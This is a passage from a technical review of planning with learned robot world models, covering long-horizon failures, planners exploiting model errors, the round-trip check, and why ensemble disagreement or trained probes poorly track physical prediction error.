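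To separate bad predictions from other causes of failure, the researchers let the planner use the real simulator as its model. The planner still imagined five steps and replanned after each one. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when the target was 20 steps away. The learned model reached 40% at that longer distance, so perfect predictions improved success there by only one percentage point.

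The likely cause is that the planner scores each rollout by how far it ends from the target state. To pick up a block, the arm may first have to move around it, which can take it further from the target. If the rollout ends before the arm reaches the block, the detour scores poorly. Many good and bad action sequences also end at nearly the same distance from a remote target, so the planner can hardly distinguish them.

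The researchers then let the learned model control the arm through whole tasks:

| | Five-step rollout | Thirty-step rollout |
|---|---|---|
| No observations after the first | 23% | 36% |
| Replanning after every step | 30% | 52% |

Replanning raised the success rate by only 7 percentage points with short rollouts but by 16 with long ones. The thirty-step planner in the table used six times as much computation as the five-step planner. When limited to the same computation, it succeeded in 47% of episodes, so the longer rollouts still helped.

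The five-step planner improved most when Alrasheed and colleagues gave it closer targets, a series of intermediate images each five steps ahead, which raised its success rate from 30% to 76%. The learned dynamics were essential, because an untrained predictor given the same kind of images in a similar test succeeded less than 1% of the time. However, the images came from an expert completing the same episode, and a robot facing a new task wouldn't have such images.

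### When the score points the wrong way

Singh examined a similar failure in a simple simulated world of two rooms joined by a door. A planner with a latent world model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, even when allowed three times as many steps. The predictor was still useful at long range, since its error 75 steps ahead was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move. The planner never imagined more than 25 steps ahead.

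The planner tried to minimise the squared distance between the features of the imagined final state and those of the goal. Singh compared distances in feature space with true distances for thousands of pairs of positions:

| True distance | Average distance in feature space |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units, the feature distance hardly changes, and at the longest distances it falls slightly. Moving away from a distant goal can therefore improve the planner's score. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, the agent ended further from the goal than it started.

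The features contained the agent's position, and a simple linear formula could recover it almost exactly. When Singh scored plans by the distance between recovered positions, success on the distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. Scoring plans with a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two images raised it to 98%. This network was worse at predicting straight-line distance, but it estimated more steps between positions on opposite sides of the wall, where the agent has to go through the door. Singh changed only the score and didn't retrain the world model.

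The accuracy of predictions still mattered for the repair. On the world model released by the method's original developers, the linear formula raised success from 14% to 70%, while the network that estimates steps reached only 34%. That world model's predictions were less accurate, and the network gave poor estimates for the imagined states.

Singh also compared four trained models and found that the ones whose feature distances best matched true distances reached the largest share of distant goals. The paper adds that success fell as one-step accuracy rose, but its numbers don't fully support this. The model with the largest one-step error, 0.829, reached 80% of the distant goals, one with an error of 0.410 reached 14%, and the most accurate, with an error of 0.116, reached 26%. The study covers one environment with one training run per model, so it shows that a bad score can cause long-range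 failure but not how often it does.

Better long-range prediction may still help elsewhere. In *Beyond the Next Step*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a latent world model to predict several steps ahead in one jump, so that a rollout needs fewer predictions and errors have fewer chances to compound. This improved planning by an average of 13% over LeWorldModel, the method whose models Singh tested, even though both methods score plans with the same kind of feature distance. But the new training also changed the features, so part of the gain may have come from more useful distances.

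A planner can therefore fail at long range even when its predictions are correct, and ensemble disagreement can't detect that kind of failure. The simulator made no prediction errors, yet the planner that used it still failed on most of the distant targets. Researchers can check for this kind of failure by running the planner with a simulator in place of the model, or by keeping the model and changing only the score.

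## Why can longer planning produce worse plans?

An agent can plan for longer by imagining more steps ahead, which helped in experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues. It can also compare more plans of the same length before it acts. With a learned model, these extra comparisons can make the chosen plan worse, because the agent becomes more likely to choose a plan whose cost the model underestimates.

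### Selection among noisy estimates

Many planners score each plan, for example by its predicted final distance from the goal, and pick the one with the lowest score. As in the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, the winner's score is too low on average even if the model's errors average zero, and the gap grows with the number of plans. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the lowest of two scores is on average 0.56 cm too low. The lowest of ten is 1.54 cm too low, and the lowest of 300, which many planners draw in each round, is about 2.9 cm too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces its figures for up to ten options.

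Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to favor plans whose cost the model underestimates, even if the errors aren't bell-shaped. The chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than that of the truly best plan, and its true cost is no lower. The model therefore underestimates the chosen plan's cost by at least as much as the best plan's. If the errors average zero for each plan, the underestimate for the chosen plan averages zero or more. Errors that all plans share do less harm because they don't change the ranking.

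When the plans are equally good, the robot is disappointed but loses nothing by its choice. It can lose when the model is less accurate about the worse plans. Suppose plans that stay on the flat floor end 10 cm from the goal, and plans that cross the wet stairs end 12 cm from it. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm on the floor and 3 cm on the stairs. The lowest predicted costs are then, on average:

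| Plans of each type | Floor | Stairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 cm | 12.0 cm |
| 2 | 9.4 cm | 10.3 cm |
| 4 | 9.0 cm | 8.9 cm |
| 10 | 8.5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 300 | 7.1 cm | 3.4 cm |

With one plan of each type, the robot usually stays on the floor. With 300 of each, it almost always takes the stairs and ends 2 cm further from the goal.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparing more candidate plans makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. Running each plan through the model several times averages out random variation but doesn't remove the model's bias.

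CEM repeats this selection in every round as it narrows its search. Early on, the candidates differ greatly in quality, so a low predicted cost usually indicates a better plan. Later the candidates are more alike, and the model's errors can account for more of the differences in their predicted costs. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* adds that the search can leave the region covered by the training data while the predicted cost keeps falling.

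### Success that peaks early

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by executing a planner's current plan after every round of its search. They used published latent world models, including DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a pretrained image network. In DINO-WM's Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In each of 30 rounds, CEM drew 300 sequences of 25 actions, and the researchers ran the average of that round's elites in the simulator, always from the same starting state.

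On 148 Wall problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the true cost, calculated from the simulator's final image, rose. With LeWorldModel, success fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another two-room task.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a classifier confidently mislabel them. Among the problems a planner has solved after at least one round, its adversarial rate is the share on which its final plan fails. On Wall, CEM found a working plan at some point for 122 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of them (52%). In all 61 cases where the researchers could compare the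 working plan with the failing one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

A planner has 30 chances to solve a problem but only one final plan, so it would lose some problems by chance even if it didn't exploit the model. The adversarial rate also leaves out problems that the search solves late. On Cube the adversarial rate was 16%, although the success rate fell by only 4 percentage points from its peak. The large fall in the success rate on Wall is therefore stronger evidence of harm than the adversarial rate alone.

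Seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner had adversarial rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had at most 8%. The seven included three world models and two planners, CEM and MPPI. MPPI weights candidates by their predicted costs instead of keeping a fixed number of elites, as CEM does.

### Why the predictions don't reveal the failure

An agent might be able to recognise an adversarial plan by its strange predicted future. Tian and colleagues took problems that CEM had already solved and tested whether several scores could distinguish later plans that still worked from those that failed. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

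| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The planner selects plans whose predicted futures end near the goal, so working and failing plans have similar predicted distances to the goal. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be, even though the planned actions would not produce that state.

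The actions were slightly more informative on Wall, where many adversarial plans used commands larger than any in the training data. Limiting every command to the training range raised success from 39% to 52% and lowered the adversarial rate to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the commands were outside the range, and the limit left the adversarial rate at 16%. A plan can fail because the model is wrong about the sequence, even if each command is ordinary.

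### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions match its predicted future. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the action that would lead from the first to the second. If the estimate differs from the planned action, the planner adds a penalty.

These world models predict one state for every block of five actions. The states before and after a block can reveal the robot's total movement but not its separate strides, because five strides of 10 cm and strides of 8, 12, 9, 11 and 10 cm both move it 50 cm. On TwoRoom, a network trained to estimate the total explained 96% of its variation, while one trained to estimate the separate actions did no better than guessing their average.

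The network g learns from pairs of real images in the log, and the world model stays unchanged. For a plan with H blocks, the mismatch is

r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

where ẑₜ and ẑₜ₊₁ are the predicted features before and after block t, and s(aₜ) is the sum of the block's planned actions. The planner then minimises ĉ + λr, where ĉ is the predicted cost. In each round it sets λ to β·σ(ĉ)/σ(r), so that the penalty has a similar influence whatever units the cost and mismatch use. Here σ is the standard deviation across the round's candidates, and β is a weight that the researchers chose on separate problems.

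Suppose a plan commands strides totalling 80 cm, but its predicted states look like real states 50 cm apart. The network estimates 50 cm, so the mismatch is (80 − 50)² = 900. A second plan that commands 50 cm and predicts a 50 cm move has no mismatch. The planner prefers the second plan if 900λ exceeds the first plan's advantage in predicted cost. The check therefore doesn't have to identify every bad plan, as long as bad plans tend to have larger mismatches than good ones.

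On Wall, the check raised CEM's success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It added at most 3.1% to planning time. The results for the seven combinations with high adversarial rates were:

| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
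| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

For MPPI, the adversarial rates are for the average plan and the success rates are for one sampled plan. The gain on Reacher is small, probably because the check assumes that actions within a block add up, and Reacher's actions are torques on the joints of an arm. In five of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, the check lowered success, for example from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on the block-pushing task Push-T. A designer should therefore measure the adversarial rate before adding the check.

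Replanning hides much of the problem on Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. CEM reached 88% success with its second plan without the check, compared with 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

### A labelling error on Wall

The adversarial rate on Wall was high because of a mismatch in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the position labels stored with them record only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position. The adversarial plans exploited this error with actions that were too large.

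When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labels corrected with the simulator, CEM's success rose to 82% and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 42% success on a sample of 50 problems, so the extra training didn't cause the improvement. The two highest rates in the table come from this faulty model, so they are weak evidence of how often well-trained models fail. But the model's overall prediction error had looked normal, and the search exposed the fault.

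The check recovered most of the lost performance without corrected labels. It also did better on Wall than the other remedies that left the labels alone:

| Method on Wall, without replanning | Success |
|---|---|
| CEM, 60 rounds | 28% |
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% |
| CEM with three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Actions limited to the training range | 52% |
| CEM stopped at its best round | 56% |
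| Penalty on disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Check on separate actions | 64% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Corrected labels, no check | 82% |

### When the search misses good plans

A longer or better search doesn't always do harm. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out that a planner can fail by missing a good plan as well as by returning an overrated one. In the Push-T training data, consecutive actions are similar, and the averages of five-action blocks account for 79% of the variation in actions. Standard CEM draws each action independently, so the five draws in a block partly cancel out, and the block averages account for only 20% of the variation it explores.

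Yin and colleagues drew one action per block and repeated it five times, keeping the same model, cost function and number of rollouts. With replanning, this change cut DINO-WM's failures on Wall from 13 to 2 in 150 episodes. Across three models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so the original search was responsible for at least 55% of the original failures. Allowing for sampling error, that share could be as low as 38%.

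This change also reduces the number of values to search on Push-T from 50 to 10, which may give the planner fewer ways to exploit the model. The results don't show how much of the gain came from finding better plans and how much from avoiding overrated ones. Repeating actions can also lead the planner to exploit the model. With a planner that executes a single sampled plan, repeated actions lowered success on Push-T, and 35.4% of the five-step movements fell outside the training range, compared with 0.7% under CEM.

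### Keeping the search near familiar trajectories

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". Their remedy is a second network trained to remove random noise from short stretches of logged states and actions. Given a stretch x, the network outputs g(x), which is almost unchanged from x if the stretch is familiar but differs from it if the stretch is unfamiliar. The planner therefore subtracts a multiple of ‖g(x) − x‖² from the predicted return.

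On a simulated running cheetah, this penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, although results varied by about 3,000 in either direction. A planner that adjusted its actions by gradient descent failed completely without the penalty and averaged 12,796 with it. Gradient descent follows the model's slopes directly, which makes it efficient at finding the model's errors as well as good plans. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, neither planner noticeably exploited the model.

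The penalty also discouraged exploration. When trained from scratch, agents learned quickly but stopped improving after about 10 episodes. Boney and colleagues acknowledge that a network meant to protect the planner will also have weaknesses, but argue that a denoising network is safer than most because it learns which direction leads back towards familiar data.

### Training on the planner's own trajectories

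Another approach is to correct the model where the planner exploits it. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, planned by gradient descent, ran the resulting actions in a simulator and trained the model on what really happened. They compared this with adversarial training, which makes small changes to logged states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to predict the original outcome anyway. Success rates over 50 trials were:

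| Task | Original model | Trained on planner's trajectories | Adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Training on the planner's trajectories helped on only one of three tasks and didn't narrow the gap between predicted and true costs. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to many false low points in the predicted cost, which gradient descent can get stuck in. Adversarial training smoothed them out, while the extra trajectories hardly changed them. The new data may correct the errors one search found but leave others for the next. The experiment used only one pass of training on these trajectories, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from many rounds. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proposes using many rounds,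 but its experiments kept the world models fixed.

Agrawal and colleagues also found almost no gap between predicted and true costs for CEM and suggested that CEM is more robust to model error. They measured the gap on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues found an adversarial rate of 0%. The two results agree, but CEM's robustness on PointMaze doesn't extend to Wall.

In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for misleading actions without new data. For a logged transition, they search for a nearby action that the model rates as a better explanation of the observed outcome than the action the agent took. Executing such actions in a simulator led further from that outcome. Penalising the model for preferring them raised LeWorldModel's success from 59% to 65% on Cube and from 73.8% to 79.4% on a strict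 version of TwoRoom.

### Confidence signals under search

A confidence measure that works on ordinary plans can fail on the plan a search selects. Suppose 100 of a planner's 300 candidates are bad, and a safeguard rejects 95 of the bad ones. If the five it misses have the best predicted scores, the planner will choose one of them and the robot will execute a bad plan.

Adding the signal to the cost makes the search look for plans that satisfy both. On Wall, the round-trip check held up well for 30 rounds, but after 60 rounds success with the check had fallen from 76% to 65%. Success hardly changed on Cube and TwoRoom.

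Training a world model to pass such a check can also make the check less informative. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models so that a network could easily recover actions from their predicted states. On Cube, the recovery error on predicted states fell by about 70%, but planning success rose only from 74% to 78%. The predicted features could encode the action in a way that real features did not. Making actions easier to recover from real states raised success to 84%.

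This matters for the stopping rules of MACURA and Infoprop, which set their limits from the model's uncertainty on logged data. A limit that 99% of logged steps satisfy may exclude far fewer than 99% of the errors in a plan chosen from 9,000 candidates. The number of search rounds therefore needs a limit too, and designers can choose it by executing the plan after each round. Tian and colleagues did this and suggest using about 50 trial problems. This is practical in a simulator, but a physical robot can't try 30 plans from the same position at the foot of the stairs.

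Kim and colleagues instead base part of their confidence measure on the training data. For each alternative action, they subtract an allowance for model error from the planner's predicted advantage. The allowance is larger when the data contain few examples of the actions involved, and a more optimistic prediction doesn't reduce it. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, decisions rated as reliable fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for the rest. But each decision was a choice of one action from a set, and counting similar examples is much harder for a sequence of 25 continuous actions.

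## Does ensemble disagreement still work when the model predicts learned features or video?

Ensemble disagreement has worked best in models of physical state. In RWM-U, which models a walking ANYmal D robot, the rank correlation between disagreement and true error was 0.90 at 100 steps. But a robot that relies on a camera usually needs a model that predicts learned features or whole images, and three studies from 2026 found that disagreement predicts the errors of such models much less reliably.

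### Two kinds of latent world model

Versions of Dreamer up to Dreamer 3 use a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which summarises the images and actions so far in a few hundred numbers called the latent state. One network updates the latent state from each new image. Another, the transition model, predicts the next latent state from only the current one and the action. Training adjusts the latent states so that a decoder can reconstruct the image and the reward from them, and brings the transition model's predictions closer to the states computed from the images. An imagined rollout uses only the transition model.

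DINO-WM gets its image features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network whose weights stay fixed. DINOv2 divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A predictor then predicts the next frame's features from the last three frames and the actions. It outputs a single prediction with no variance, so designers who want an uncertainty estimate have to add one, usually by training several predictors.

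Both designs measure disagreement and training error as distances between features. The same distance could mean that the robot's foot is in the wrong place or that the floor is slightly the wrong shade. To measure the physical error, researchers need another network that converts features into positions, and a simulator that supplies the true positions.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

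In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement tracks physical error in RSSMs. They trained Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks, five times each, with the original RSSM and with a later version whose latent state is made of discrete categories. For each agent, they trained five networks to predict the next latent state and measured the networks' disagreement much as MACURA does. They picked the ten starting states where the networks agreed most and the ten where they agreed least, and ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state. At every step, they decoded the body's position and compared it with the position the simulator reached under the same actions.

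The physical error grew along rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but ensemble disagreement didn't. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it started high and quickly fell to the same low level. When the RSSM received a new image before each prediction, errors from familiar states stayed small and errors from unfamiliar states shrank.

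Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of latent states towards which the transition model pulls its rollouts. A toy system with one number as its state shows how an attractor can hide error. Suppose the training data lie near 0, and the networks disagree by a tenth of the state's distance from 0. In reality the state grows by a tenth at every step, but the model halves it. Starting from 4, the rollout goes as follows:

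| Step | True state | Predicted state | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5.32 | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 6.44 | 0.13 | 6.32 | 0.01 |

A robot's rollout might start from an image of the robot tipping over on the stairs. If the transition model learned mostly from ordinary walking, it may predict a normal stride within a few prediction steps. All five networks in the ensemble agree about normal strides, so disagreement is low even though the real robot has fallen.

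The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence about disagreement. The researchers plotted the latent states in two dimensions and saw rollouts from unfamiliar states join the paths of ordinary ones on every task, but an ensemble that predicts physical state, trained on a similar cheetah task, became unstable and disagreed strongly. However, they used only the best training run for each task, and they describe these plots as observations rather than firm findings.

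Imagined rollouts also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. A likely reason is that the familiar states come largely from an agent that had learned to do well. Rollouts that drift towards those states therefore predict high rewards, and a policy that learns from them will tend to favour the actions that produce them.

This would undermine several of the methods for handling uncertainty. A penalty like MOPO's would be smallest late in the rollout, where the error is largest. A threshold like MACURA's could stop a rollout that starts somewhere unfamiliar, but it would be unlikely to stop one that starts somewhere familiar and slowly goes wrong. Berger and colleagues didn't train policies with either method, so it is unknown how much performance would suffer.

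### Ranking errors in feature space

The rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.03 mentioned earlier come from *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, which studied five predictors that share DINOv2's fixed features on a simulated cheetah running task. Disagreement between the predictors ranked feature errors well when behaviour was close to that of a policy trained for the task, but under random actions the 95% interval for the correlation included zero. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either became less familiar. This is a problem for planners, which have to compare many action sequences that no trained policy would choose.

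The study also tried to repair the ranking by mixing disagreement equally with a measure of distance from the training data. This helped slightly on the original five predictors. The researcher then applied the same mixture, without adjusting it, to LeWorldModel and to TD-MPC2, a latent model whose training uses the task's rewards. The rank correlations with error were:

| Model | Disagreement | Distance from the data | Equal mixture |
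|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

Disagreement alone was the best of the three measures on both models. Its usefulness varies a great deal between latent models, and a correction that works for one may not work for another.

Ranking feature errors is also of limited use, because predicted features can change in roughly the right way while the physical prediction is wrong. The same study varied the cheetah's motor commands over five steps and compared the predicted and real effects on its running speed. In three LeWorldModel networks, the overall predicted change in features pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change. But the part that encoded speed pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the real one and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, so it would have been more accurate to assume that the commands had no effect.

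The five DINOv2 predictors did better, but their predictions explained at most about 6% of the variation in how the commands affected speed. The same measurement explained about 39% when it used images of the real outcomes. Disagreement therefore ranked feature errors well even though the ensemble had learned little about how actions change the cheetah's speed.

### Measuring error in physical units

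*Nothing to Disagree About* directly compared ensemble disagreement with physical error. It trained an ensemble of three DINO-WM predictors on Push-T, where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A separate network recovered the block's position from the predicted features, so the researchers could measure errors in pixels. The simulator's frame is 512 pixels wide, and the limbs of the T are 30 pixels thick.

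Disagreement ranked one-step predictions by their physical error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. When the predictors ran on their own output, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Unfamiliar actions had a similar effect to the one in the cheetah study. After ten steps, they raised the typical error from 38 to 99 pixels but raised disagreement by only a fifth.

The researchers then changed the environment partway through an episode. An imagined rollout that began before the change contains no information about it, so they gave the predictors the last three real frames and asked for one step at a time. They compared 200 pairs of episodes that were identical until the change. The table shows how many times larger each quantity became, including the observed residual, which is the difference between the prediction and the next real frame:

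| Change | Physical error | Observed residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | – | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the block keeps sliding after the pusher stops. The predictors made much larger errors there but disagreed less than before. Two steps after the shove, once its effect was in the predictors' input, disagreement fell to 0.74 of its normal level. The lighting change did not affect the physics, and the 1.04 came from the position-reading network performing poorly on the new images. Yet the lighting change raised disagreement more than any physical change did.

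An alarm based on disagreement would therefore do worse here than one that went off at random. With its threshold set to go off in 5% of unchanged episodes, it went off in only 2% of episodes with a slippery floor and 3% of episodes with a shove.

Disagreement still fell on the slippery floor when the researchers compared only steps with similar amounts of movement. Movement could have distorted the earlier comparisons because disagreement rose with how far the block moved. But the block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor, so this effect should have raised disagreement there.

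### Unfamiliar inputs and changed rules

The features might not have contained evidence of the slippery floor, or the predictors might have failed to use that evidence. To check the features, the researchers trained a classifier on the same three frames. It distinguished the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77, so some evidence was available. The classifier may have relied partly on where the block had ended up rather than how it was moving.

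One check of the predictors replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion. On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels across the three real frames, and this movement was the best clue to where it would slide next. Removing it raised the ensemble members' feature error by less than 3% and slightly lowered the published DINO-WM model's error. Replacing the earlier frames with ones from a different episode raised the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by about a quarter. The predictors therefore used what the earlier frames showed but almost entirely ignored how the block had moved between them.

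A predictor could fit the training data without learning to estimate friction. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action nearly determine the next frame. Friction was also the same in every training episode.

Statisticians distinguish two ways new conditions can differ from the training data. Let x be the model's input and y what happens next. In covariate shift, the inputs become unfamiliar, so p(x) changes. New lamps on the stairs would cause this, because the robot's camera images would look different. In concept shift, the same input leads to a different outcome, so p(y|x) changes. This would happen if the steps had a film of oil that the camera couldn't see, because they would look the same but the robot's foot would slide further.

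Disagreement can respond to covariate shift, but it didn't detect the concept shift on Push-T, much as it wouldn't detect the worn motor in the earlier example. Unlike in the motor example, the Push-T frames contained evidence of the change, but the predictors hadn't learned to use it.

The paper argues, but doesn't test, that a more varied ensemble wouldn't solve this because its members won't disagree if they all ignore the block's motion. Their predictions might differ if different training methods or image networks led some members to use the motion. The paper suggests a predictor that estimates friction and similar properties from recent history, as one method for legged robots does from about half a second of movement. Another option is to use the observed residual, which rose with every physical change listed in the table.

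The ensemble is the study's main weakness. Each of its three members trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model and had more than twice its feature error on held-out data. A fully trained ensemble could behave differently, although the published model also ignored the block's motion. The ratios compare matched episodes, so a general excess of disagreement would mostly cancel out. The study also covers only one task, in a simulator without randomness. The position-reading network had a typical error of 4.8 pixels, not far below the predictors' 7.9, but correcting for this error raised the slippery-floor ratio from 2.79 to 3.04.

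### Where the studies disagree

The attractor that Berger and colleagues describe didn't appear on Push-T. Over 50 imagined steps, disagreement grew roughly linearly but became progressively worse at ranking errors. On the cheetah task, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* found that predictions moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but it didn't find the full pattern that the study had defined in advance as evidence of an attractor.

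Differences in the models or in the measurements could explain this. An RSSM learns its latent states and transitions together, while DINO-WM's features were fixed before its predictor saw any robot data. Berger and colleagues compared one-step predictions from each state along a single rollout, so disagreement could fall again. On Push-T, each ensemble member predicted its own trajectory, so small differences could add up, as in the earlier example of a robot drifting sideways.

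The two problems need different fixes. If disagreement shrinks as a rollout returns to familiar states, a running total like Infoprop's might help, because it would keep the uncertainty from the early steps. It wouldn't help on the slippery floor, because disagreement never rose there.

### A trained confidence measure for robot video

Some world models generate video of what a robot's camera would see. These models can have billions of parameters, so training an ensemble of five is very expensive. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3, a method that instead trains a small network, called a probe, to predict where a single video model is wrong.

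The video model generates frames from a camera image and a sequence of robot actions. The probe uses the video model's internal features to estimate the probability q that each small part of each frame is accurate, meaning that its error is below a chosen threshold. Training minimises (q − y)², where y is 1 if the part was accurate and 0 if not. The average loss is lowest when q equals the true probability that the part is accurate. If similar parts are accurate 70% of the time, a q of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.21, while a q of 1 has an average loss of 0.30.

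Mei and colleagues tested C3 on recordings of two kinds of robot arm, from the Bridge and DROID datasets. On DROID, C3's confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. In one example from Bridge, the video model generated a nonexistent green object in the robot's gripper, and the probe marked that area as unreliable.

However, the probe's confidence was only weakly related to the size of the error. Higher confidence should mean a smaller error, so the correlation should be negative. It was −0.17 on Bridge for the version that accepts any threshold, −0.37 for a version trained on one threshold, and −0.15 on DROID. A well-calibrated probe can still rank predictions poorly. If 80% of all parts were accurate, a probe that always output 80% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish a good prediction from a bad one.

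The researchers also generated several videos from the same input and used their spread as a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. This spread had a correlation of 0.42 with error, slightly stronger than the 0.36 for C3 in the same comparison, but C3 needs only one video.

The C3 paper tested its method in unfamiliar conditions using 50 sequences recorded with a real robot arm, ten for each of five changes: new backgrounds, new lighting, more clutter, new target objects, and soft items such as towels attached to the gripper. Calibration was only slightly worse than in normal conditions. But all these changes were visible, and the attachments were chosen to avoid noticeably altering how the arm moved. The experiment therefore tested unfamiliar inputs, not a hidden change in how objects move, such as a slippery table would cause. The paper also notes that the theory behind its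 calibration applies only within the training distribution.

### Vague prompts and missing knowledge

*How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) studies models that generate video from a written prompt. Its method, S-QUBED, treats the model as a black box and requires no extra training. A language model first writes ten more specific versions of the prompt, and the video model then makes ten videos from each. For "a cat doing something", the specific prompts will differ widely, and S-QUBED counts this spread as aleatoric uncertainty. If ten videos from one specific prompt differ widely in content, it counts that spread as epistemic uncertainty, because the model seems to lack knowledge of what the prompt describes.

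The second step can count variation due to chance as ignorance. Even a model with the correct probabilities for a die would show different numbers across repeated videos of one roll. The step can also miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. In the paper's opening example, a request for "Jeff Einstein" produces a video of Albert Einstein. If all ten videos showed Albert, their spread would be small even though they were all wrong.

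S-QUBED was tested on Cosmos-Predict2, an openly available video model, with prompts from two video collections, Panda-70M and VidGen-1M. Accuracy meant how closely the generated videos matched the original in meaning, as scored by CLIP, a network that compares images and text. On Panda-70M, higher total uncertainty went with lower accuracy at the 99% significance level. On VidGen-1M the result reached 89.9%, short of the usual 95%. These levels reflect the evidence that a relationship exists and don't measure its strength.

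S-QUBED could warn a user about an unreliable video, but it doesn't help a robot choose between plans. Its prompts contain no robot actions, and generating 100 videos per estimate would be far too slow for a planner that compares hundreds of action sequences.

### Predicting which tasks a video model gets wrong

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) trains a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks. It defines a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match reality, and distinguishes three kinds. The model can misrepresent the scene before it predicts anything, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with one from its training data. It can produce the same future whatever action the robot takes. Or it can predict an impossible event partway through a rollout, such as the ball in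 Pong jumping back into play after a point.

They propose three warning signs that need no extra training:

- **Round-trip error:** turn the predicted features into an image, convert the image back into features, and measure the change. Features that don't correspond to any familiar image tend to change more.
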